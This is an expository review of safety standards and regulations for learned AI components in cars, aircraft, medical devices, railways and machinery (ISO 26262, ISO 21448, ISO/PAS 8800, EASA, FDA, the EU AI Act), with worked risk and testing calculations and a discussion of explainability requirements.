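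The vocabulary also differs from that of safety engineering. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a lost contract or a damaged reputation. Safety engineers use the word to mean the likelihood and severity of a harm, so they need a separate scale for injuries. ISO/IEC 23894 also uses "AI system" broadly, to cover any engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives people set. Nolte and colleagues object that this includes any program that follows rules written by people, so even a radar system that brakes at a fixed distance would count.

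Good organisation prevents some accidents. If an operator moves a shuttle from daytime to evening service, a management system can make a named person responsible for noticing that the test results no longer apply. The product standards cover what that person should then demand from the engineers.

### ISO 26262: rating the hazard

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508, starts from a malfunction and combines it with a driving situation. For the pedestrian detector, the malfunction might be that the emergency brake does not act when someone steps into the road. Engineers then rate the event on three scales, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain:

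- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, with survival uncertain).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability, the chance that the driver can still prevent the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. For ratings of S1 and C1 upwards, the table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives "QM" (quality management), which means the standard sets no ASIL requirements and the manufacturer's normal quality control is enough.

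The following ratings are illustrative, and a real team could argue about each of them.

| Where the detector is used | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town car with an attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Driverless car in the same town | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Slow truck with a driver, on a site where people rarely cross | S3 | E2 | C1 | 6 | QM |

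The same software can thus fall anywhere from the strictest level to none. Removing the driver raises the level, and Abbaspour and colleagues expect this to affect more systems as automation increases. A driver may also be less able to prevent harm than the table suggests. In low sun, a driver facing the same glare as the camera may miss the same pedestrian, in which case C3 would be more realistic than C2.

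The requirements that follow from an ASIL concern malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images, a memory error that changes one of the network's weights, or a bug in the program that loads the weights. They do not cover cases where everything works but the network's score still falls just under the threshold, as it might on a winter afternoon. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to the weaknesses of deep neural networks, although they note that the standard does not explicitly mention such networks.

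### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the emergency brake and looks at a phone. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. A backlit pedestrian is an unknown hazardous scenario if nobody has tested the detector against the sun. The scenario becomes known once a test driver comes across it, and stops being hazardous once the developers have retrained the detector, or barred its use in low sun, and shown that this works. The goal is to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups acceptably small.

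ISO 21448 also requires engineers to look at more events than ISO 26262 does. Abbaspour and colleagues report that it calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. (They write "or" in one place, but their worked tables use "and", which makes more sense because an event that injures nobody needs no such assessment.) Exposure is not part of this first test, so the truck in the table above needs an assessment even though ISO 26262 rates it QM.

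According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, some people in the industry mistakenly treat a QM component as irrelevant to safety. Their counterexample is a hands-off driving function that switches on outside the roads it was built for. It rates QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but it still needs an assessment under ISO 21448. Their reading of the two standards is sound, but a single constructed example cannot show how many dangerous components have escaped analysis in this way.

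To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, manufacturers can use one of several principles:

- ALARP, the British test described earlier.
- GAMAB, a French rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
- Positive risk balance, under which the safety benefits must outweigh any new risks.
- Minimal endogenous mortality, which compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

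These principles can lead to different conclusions. A detector that saves ten pedestrians a year but kills one whom a human driver would have seen has a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would still have to ask whether a reasonably cheap measure could have saved that pedestrian.

Engineers then turn the chosen criterion into a validation target for each class of scenario. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one dangerous miss per million kilometres and 5 per cent of driving is at dusk. If it reserves half the allowance for dusk, the detector may make one dangerous miss per 100,000 kilometres of dusk driving and one per 1.9 million kilometres at other times. A failure-free test has to be about three times as long as the interval it is meant to show, so the testers need about 300,000 kilometres at dusk and 5.7 million at other times without a dangerous miss.

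The split is convenient for the testers, but it lets the detector be 19 times worse per kilometre at dusk. Whoever sets the validation targets therefore also decides how to share the risk among pedestrians.

Sorting scenarios into known and unknown assumes that their descriptions include everything that affects the component's behavior. Engineers can identify those factors for a hand-written rule by reading its code. A neural network may react to something the descriptions omit, such as glare from wet asphalt, in which case a "known" scenario contains variations that nobody has examined. ISO 21448 was not written to address this problem, and Pavlitska and colleagues note that it does not explicitly mention deep neural networks.

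### ISO/PAS 8800: from the vehicle to the training data

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the document that deals with the network itself. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue before it agrees on a full standard. This one applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It defines AI more narrowly than the organisational frameworks do. Under its definition, an AI model produces an inference or prediction without being completely defined by human knowledge, which includes the pedestrian detector but not a radar with a fixed braking distance.

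The document links the vehicle's behaviour to the model through a chain of cause and effect. For the pedestrian at dusk, the chain has four links:

1. The low sun washes out the person's outline. This is the triggering condition.
2. The training set contained few backlit people, so the network is weak at recognising them. This is the functional insufficiency.
3. The score stays below the threshold, and the detector reports an empty road. This is the AI error.
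4. The car does not brake.

Developers can act at any link, but the second is the hardest to establish. The recording of the incident shows the first and third, but a lack of backlit people in the training data is only one possible reason for the low score. If labelling mistakes caused it, adding more images with the same mistakes would not help.

Work on the model follows an AI safety lifecycle. Developers first outline the safety argument and set safety requirements for the AI system, then prepare the data, build and test the model, and monitor it in use. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary of the document, the requirements come from six sources: the functions the system must perform, safety requirements passed down from the vehicle, the definition of the possible inputs, desired properties such as robustness, a safety analysis of the AI system, and insufficiencies found in operation.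 For the safety analysis, they recommend mostly familiar methods, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA.

The most distinctive addition is the separate lifecycle that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the dataset, with requirements, design, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance, much as older standards do for software. Each safety requirement must be linked to the dataset requirements that serve it, and each dataset requirement must be linked back. If a detector has to recognise pedestrians in low sun, an auditor can check which image requirement follows from this and how many images meet it. The auditor can also trace any group of images back to its purpose. These links partly restore the written specification that a learned component lacks, but they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

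Developers first verify that the AI system meets its own requirements, and then validate that meeting them has the intended effect in the vehicle. The two results can differ widely. Suppose that a detector analyses ten images a second, that a pedestrian is in view for three seconds, and that the detector misses the person in 1 per cent of images. If the errors were independent, it would almost never miss the same person in all 30 images. But if the sun shines into the camera for all three seconds, the errors are not independent, and the 1 per cent error rate is a poor guide to how often the car will fail to brake. Nolte and colleagues cite an urgent call for research on how a model's performance figures relate to the safety of the whole system.

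After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the AI system, be ready to respond to unacceptable risks, and obtain a new approval for any modified version before it goes back into operation. The new approval is required because retraining can change a network's whole behaviour, but it also makes frequent retraining expensive. For systems that continue to learn while in use, ISO/PAS 8800 says only that other requirements may apply.

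Two other documents cover the automated vehicle as a whole. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), ISO/TS 5083 combines the approaches of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions without a supervising driver. The American standard UL 4600 requires rigorous justification of each safety claim. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard explicitly names problems of neural networks such as deliberate attacks and non-deterministic behaviour.

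Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, doubt that standards alone can justify an end-to-end system, in which learned software handles every step from camera image to steering command. Validated standards for such systems do not yet exist. An end-to-end system may also have no separate pedestrian detector to which engineers could assign a requirement.

### What the road-vehicle documents require on explainability

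The general and automotive documents require little that is specific on explainability. Pavlitska and colleagues compare nine standards and laws, and do not list explainability among the weaknesses of neural networks that ISO 21448 covers. They credit ISO/PAS 8800 with addressing it, along with robustness and generalisation (performance on inputs unlike the training data). But the countermeasures they list from that document are redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images). These can make a detector safer, but they do not show an engineer why it missed a person. Explainability is also absent from the model properties they list from ISO/PAS 8800, which are robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness.

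*「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介*, by the Taiwanese legal researcher 陳 (2025), lists the lack of explainability among the challenges of AI systems in vehicles, because developers cannot easily follow a model's internal logic. Recognising this problem is much weaker than requiring a particular kind of evidence about it, and on these accounts a manufacturer could probably satisfy ISO/PAS 8800 without using any explanation tool. Such a tool would fit most naturally in the safety analysis, where engineers have to find out why an AI error occurred.

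### AMLAS: turning the work into an argument

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building one. The table applies its six stages to the pedestrian detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages and their results. The examples in the table's right-hand column are illustrative.

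| Stage | Main result | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Report pedestrians early enough for the car to stop from 30 km/h |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms that developers can test | Miss at most 1 in 1,000 people within 30 metres, at dusk as well as by day |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, reasons why they suffice, and datasets | A minimum number of backlit people, from the camera model that the car will use |
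| 4. Model learning | A model, a development log and internal test results | The trained network, with a record of rejected versions |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log | Results on images that played no part in development |
| 6. Model deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Tests in the car, including what happens when the detector is wrong |

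At each stage, the team fills in a template for one part of the argument and attaches the evidence. Together, these parts form the detector's contribution to the vehicle's safety case. If the network fails verification for dusk conditions, the team goes back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data.

In the third stage, the data requirements must address four properties: relevance to the place of use, accuracy of the labels, balance between different kinds of example, and completeness of coverage. Imrie and colleagues illustrate accuracy with images of skin lesions, which at least three experts should check and label as cancerous if in doubt. This suits screening, because a false alarm usually leads to another examination. Labelling every doubtful shape on the road as a pedestrian would teach the detector to report shadows as pedestrians, and the car would brake for them. Balance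 can also conflict with relevance. A test set with as many dusk images as daytime images gives a good estimate of performance at dusk, but the overall miss rate on that set will not match the rate in use.

Imrie and colleagues adapt the original method from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, so the third stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four properties then apply to the source of the experience, usually a simulator. Accuracy means that the simulated vehicle moves like the real one, and completeness means that the simulation covers the real operating environment. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. These targets illustrate the procedure and are far less strict than a real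 vehicle would need.

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, which the wider safety case must show. If the requirements don't account for people stepping out from behind parked vans, the detector can pass all six stages and still lead to an accident. Chen and colleagues add that producing the evidence is laborious and mostly manual, and that AMLAS concentrates on development and does not fully cover systems that learn while in use.

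### ISO/IEC TR 5469: grading technology and use

Engineers outside the car industry can use a more general document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which was published in January 2024 and remains current. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

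TR 5469 grades AI on two scales. One of them, the technology class, measures how far a technique can comply with existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. A model based on a known scientific relationship, such as the one between the temperature and pressure of a gas in a closed tank, can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets those standards. This is hard to show when no scientific model of the behaviour exists. For example, no formula links the pixels of an image to the presence of a pedestrian, so a pedestrian detector is at the difficult end of the scale.

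The usage level describes how much the AI affects the system. A network that triggers the emergency brake has a direct effect. If developers use the same network only to search old recordings for scenes with pedestrians, its mistakes affect the system indirectly, through the choice of test scenes. TR 5469 combines class and level into a qualitative overview of relative risk. The overview gives no failure rates, so it can help a team choose between designs but cannot replace a SIL or an ASIL.

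The two scales are useful because they separate two ways of reducing risk. A team can choose a more transparent technique, which changes the class, or give the AI a less critical task, which changes the usage level. Winther and Fredriksen's proposal to keep AI out of the safety function is an example of the second. If engineers cannot show directly that a technique complies, TR 5469 describes another approach, in which they derive acceptance criteria for each of three stages in realising the AI system.

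Its list of obstacles to verification resembles the failed assumptions described in the previous section. It includes the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage, and drift over time. The introduction also warns against continuous learning, because the system gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, and because the common cases that keep arriving can crowd out rare but critical ones. A detector that kept learning from everyday traffic would see thousands of ordinary crossings for every pedestrian in low sun.

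TR 5469 discusses transparency and explainability as a property that affects risk, but its coverage of verification and validation methods includes only a short note on explainable AI.

### Standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a three-part successor to TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements for engineers to use together with the functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2, proposed in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, offers guidance on the same topics. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* provides examples and is a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to design or check safety functions.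 According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning.

Moving from a report to requirements matters more than any change in subject matter, because an assessor can check a product against a requirement. It is unclear when a revision of IEC 61508 itself will appear or what it will require of learned components.

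The automotive documents are also moving towards full standards. On 7 October 2026, ISO's committee registered two new projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Since June 2026, ISO has also had two other projects, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to specific automotive uses and one on measurement, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

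In September 2026, China announced that it would lead an international standard on AI safety in vehicles for the first time. The state news site China.org.cn reported this in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026). China's standards administration has approved the start of the project, which Chinese and American experts lead jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and other countries. The article gives no ISO number, so it is unclear how the project relates to the two that ISO registered in October.

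Li Bo, a senior researcher at the Chinese institute for automotive standards, said that the standard should turn general principles into measurable limits. He called the failure rate one of the most important measures for autonomous driving and gave its limit as one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which he said engineers would have to divide among the AI subsystems and scenarios. The organisational frameworks do not include numerical limits of this kind.

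One failure in 10,000 hours is ten times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508. At 100 km/h, it equals one event per million kilometres, the example target used by Abbaspour and colleagues. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about 100 such incidents daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on what counts as an incident, which the article does not define. It could be anything from an unnecessary stop to a collision.

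Unlike the targets for aircraft, this limit could be tested by manufacturers. About 30,000 hours without an incident would demonstrate it at 95 per cent confidence, which would take 100 cars a month at ten hours a day. Dividing the limit among subsystems makes the test longer. If five AI subsystems received equal shares, each could fail once in 50,000 hours, and the same fleet would need five months to demonstrate this. Retraining the pedestrian detector during that time would restart its count of hours.

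## Rules for aircraft, medical devices, railways and machinery

An aircraft maker cannot put a component into service until an authority approves it. If the component was trained on data, the maker must address the difficulties this creates with evidence the authority accepts. Medical devices, trains and some machines also need outside approval, but their rules have adapted to learned components at very different speeds.

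### Aircraft: assurance of the learning process

Aviation engineers rate each failure by the worst effect it could have. The rating limits how often the failure may occur and sets a development assurance level, which, like a SIL, determines how rigorously engineers must work. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the levels at which it will initially allow supervised learning.

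| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | Open to supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | No |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | No |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | Yes |
| Minor | More than 10⁻⁵ allowed | D | Yes |

EASA allows models trained without labels only at level D. In conventional designs, two independent items can often be built to a lower level than the function they jointly serve, but EASA does not allow this reduction inside the part of the system that contains the model. This is a sensible precaution because the case that failures would be independent is weak.

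At the stricter levels, engineers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and run tests that exercise every decision in the program. These checks reveal little about a neural network, because its code consists mostly of multiplications and additions. A handful of images can exercise all of that code without showing whether the weights are right. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from SAE International, an engineering society that writes many aviation standards, lists the concerns a new standard would have to resolve.

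EASA's answer is learning assurance. It means planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs. EASA draws the process as a W, because developers verify the model twice. For a camera system that finds the runway, one of EASA's own use cases, the steps would be roughly these:

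1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. It includes weather, but also image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.
2. They set quality requirements for the data, such as known origin and accurate labels, and prepare separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and verify its performance, stability and robustness.
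4. They convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since rounding the weights to fewer digits, for example, can change its answers.
5. They check the integrated component against the requirements from the first step.

Among the harder objectives is a generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than in tests. One common bound shows the difficulty. If a model has an error rate of *ê* on *n* independent test images, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is at most

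ê + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 images the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so an observed rate of 1 per cent supports a claim that the true rate is at most 2.2 per cent. Shrinking the margin to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images. The bound holds only if the test images cover the same mix of conditions as the flights will. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, and suggests using mathematical proof. Researchers used the Reluplex program to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, but those networks take only five numbers as input, while a camera image has millions.

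### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, about how an application produces its results. It says that developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators need detail about the model's inner workings, while pilots and air traffic controllers need information that fits their current task.

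If the runway finder reports a runway in the wrong place, an engineer may want a map of the pixels that influenced the answer, to see whether the model relied on a road beside the airfield. A pilot on final approach has no time to study such a map and would find a plain message that the system has lost confidence in the runway's position more useful. EASA proposes to judge explanations for operators by their understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It lists building the operator's trust as one purpose of explanations, but notes that some, such as a malfunction warning, will not increase trust in the system.

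The concept paper contains nine objectives for the engineers' side, three of which concern the explanations themselves. Under these three, applicants identify who needs explanations, describe the need, and document the methods that will meet it. The methods should at least help strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias, and show the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA names saliency maps, a type of attribution method, among the candidates, but calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research.

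The other six objectives cover confidence estimates, monitoring and data recording. For example, the system must check that its inputs lie inside the design domain and store what investigators need to reconstruct events. These safeguards are valuable, but a record that the camera image was unusually dark is not enough to explain why the model mistook a road for a runway. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite because it considers explanations impractical until a model's performance has been established.

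### The state of the aviation rules

None of this binds applicants yet. The concept paper shows them what EASA is likely to expect, and EASA can apply it to individual projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation through EASA's own rules, not directly.

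*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the generic framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. The list of recent work that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September does not include that proposal, but it does include a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

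The industry standard that should supply much of the practical detail is also late. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the two organisations aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. Until the standard is published, applicants have EASA's objectives but no finished, agreed way of meeting them.

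### Medical devices: ISO 14971 and its machine learning guide

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. They apply the usual risk management loop to both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and weigh the overall residual risk against the medical benefit. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer defines its own criteria in advance.

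ISO 14971 separates a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to it. The probability of harm is then the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P₂ the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose software that marks suspicious spots on lung scans misses 2 per cent of tumours, and that in one such case in ten the radiologist also overlooks the tumour and the delay harms the patient. The risk is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000 patients with a tumour.

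Training on data makes both factors unstable. P₁ changes with the hospital's patients and scanners. P₂ depends on how carefully radiologists check areas the software has not marked. If they rely on the software and overlook three in ten of the tumours it misses, instead of one in ten, the risk triples even though the model has not changed. When nobody can estimate a probability, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer evaluate the risk from the possible consequences alone, which is better for rare model errors than inventing a number.

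In 2023, the American standards body AAMI and Britain's BSI released a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, published as AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971. It leaves the standard's process unchanged and adds questions and examples about data quality and origin, bias, systems that continue to learn, and the kind of excessive reliance described above. A team that works through them is less likely to overlook the radiologist's behaviour, but the guide provides no failure rates and no test for whether a dataset is good enough.

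These rules put only modest emphasis on explaining how a model works. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, the model's logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if nobody can describe the model's logic. Yet readable logic can expose a hazard, as doctors found with a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

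### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to an approved device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. For a model that could improve every few months, this either delays improvements or discourages them. Congress therefore gave the agency explicit power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI software, of December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

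- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The maker of the lung software might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. Its protocol could require the updated model to find at least 98 per cent of tumours on the new scanner and do no worse on any of the old ones. If the update passes, the maker can release it to hospitals without a new submission. The maker would need a new submission to release an update that fails or to make a change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for heart disease.

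This is more workable than ISO/PAS 8800's approach of approving every modified vehicle model anew, and it does not weaken the evidence as long as the tests are sound. However, repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If the criteria give each inadequate version a 5 per cent chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries ten on independent test sets has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, that at least one will pass. Reusing a single test set is also a risk, because developers gradually fit the model to it. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or tighten the criteria with each one.

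The AI Act has a similar rule. If a provider specifies and documents changes to a continuously learning system at the first conformity assessment, those changes do not count as a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

### Railways: why explanation tools are not ready

European railways use the SIL grades of IEC 61508 through their own standards, such as EN 50126 and EN 50129. On the Copenhagen Metro, for instance, the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4 and vehicle door control is SIL 3. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who all work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance.

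They compare the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy typical of AI models with the hazard rates that SILs allow. The two figures have different units, since accuracy is measured per decision and a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. A detector that makes one decision a second with 99 per cent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour, while SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Most errors are harmless, and a system can combine many images before it acts, but to meet SIL 4, dangerous failures would have to be more than a billion times rarer than the detector's errors.

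Two of the measures that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose follow the pattern of aviation. One is an explicit operational design domain, for which the German standards bodies DIN and DKE published a railway specification in May 2025. The other is a robustness certificate for individual predictions. Developers can build a network so that its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. If an obstacle detector's score is 0.7, its threshold is 0.5 and *K* is 1, no image change measuring less than 0.2 can lower the score below the threshold. If the margin is too small, the train can fall back on another sensor or a human. The certificate does not establish that the original prediction was correct.

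Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' third subject is explanation tools, where they see important gaps. Railway engineers already use these tools on working systems to debug models that recognise signals or classify wheel defects. For safety-related use, they object that research has concentrated on images, while much railway data consists of tables and time series. Their more fundamental objection is that a tool applied after training gives a representation of the model's reasoning that may differ from what the model does.

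Their example is SHAP, an attribution method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. To measure a feature's influence, SHAP compares predictions with and without it, and common versions replace the removed feature with values from other records. Consider a model that uses trip length and fare to predict whether a passenger will take an express train. Long trips cost more, so replacing the fare alone can produce a 300-kilometre journey for the price of a tram ticket. The training data contained no such case, so the model's prediction for it is weak evidence of how the model treats real passengers. Before relying on the result, an engineer has to check that the features are sufficiently independent, and in railway data they often will not be.

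Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that only a model readable by design, such as a small decision tree, currently guarantees a trustworthy explanation. They cite a 1991 expert system for an electronic interlocking. In their abstract they are more optimistic, describing methods for all three subjects as ready for railway applications. Both passages fit the reading that the tools are ready for debugging but cannot yet serve as safety evidence. The paper is a review with no new experiments, so its conclusions rest on the technical argument and on what a manufacturer is prepared to put into service.

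### Machinery: Article 9 of the AI Act

Machine builders traditionally reduce risk in a fixed order. They design the hazard out if they can, then add guards and other protection, and finally warn and instruct the user. The AI Act sets the same order for high-risk AI. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI safety component of a machine is high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it.

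Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. One example is a metal press that uses a camera and a neural network to stop the ram when a hand comes near.

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use. The network might miss a hand in a grey glove against grey steel.
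2. It estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Operators annoyed by false stops might tape over part of the lens.
3. It evaluates further risks that emerge from data collected after sale, such as near misses with oily gloves.
4. It adopts measures in the traditional order. It could require brightly coloured gloves and retrain the network on them, add a light curtain that works without AI, and then instruct and train the users.
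5. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.
6. It tests the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance.
7. It considers whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Apprentices with smaller hands would be a case in point.

Most of this is familiar from ISO 14971, and the Act defines risk as safety engineers do. Article 9 differs from conventional practice in two ways. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes risks such as poor shift scheduling at the customer's factory. It also calls for eliminating or reducing risks through design "as far as technically feasible". This phrase does not mention cost, whereas ALARP lets an owner omit a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate. It is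 unknown how strictly authorities will interpret the phrase. As with the organisational frameworks, the provider still has to choose the acceptable miss rate.

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is intended to evolve, and the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems of this kind must also record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. It is debatable whether a network with frozen weights counts as "self-evolving". If it does not, a press that uses such a network to detect hands might avoid both the compulsory outside assessment and the high-risk class that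 depends on it, even though the network could miss a hand as easily as a self-evolving one.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap, and machine builders have objected to satisfying both for one product. During negotiations on the 2026 Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, legislators considered bringing the AI requirements into machinery law, as the Act already does for aircraft, cars and trains. Builders need to check the Act's amended list of product laws to see whether Article 9 binds them directly or only through the Machinery Regulation.

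The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason for the delay was that the European standards were not ready. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft when the dates moved. Once it is final and the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with Article 9. ISO/IEC 23894 cannot replace it, because that standard addresses risks to an organisation's objectives.

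### What the AI Act asks of explanations

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation of its design and logic. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, but only for uses listed in Annex III. The right may therefore cover a rejected job applicant but not a worker injured by the press. None of these provisions prescribes a particular explanation tool.

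Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten tools from 1 to 5 on properties that they took from the research literature, such as faithfulness and stability. ChatGPT produced first estimates, all of which the researchers then changed after reviewing studies of each tool. They weighted each property by how strongly the Act's provisions call for it. For technical documentation, the score is the average of three parts. SHAP gets

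- (5 + 5 + 3) / 15 = 0.87 for faithfulness to the model,
- (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.80 for robustness,
- 3 / 5 = 0.60 for level of detail,

and an overall score of 0.76. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build readable rules, comes second with 0.73. Sovrano and colleagues varied the weights of the legal requirements by up to 20 per cent and found the same rankings. They did not vary the ratings themselves, to which the result is more sensitive. Lowering just one of SHAP's top marks from 5 to 4 gives 0.73 and a tie.

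Those top scores are for including every feature that influenced the output and no others. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues doubt that SHAP does this when features are correlated. The scores assume exact calculation and careful use. They can help a provider draw up a shortlist, but Sovrano and colleagues caution that they do not prove compliance. An engineer would still have to test the chosen tool on the specific model.

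### Can methods built for physical harm protect fundamental rights?

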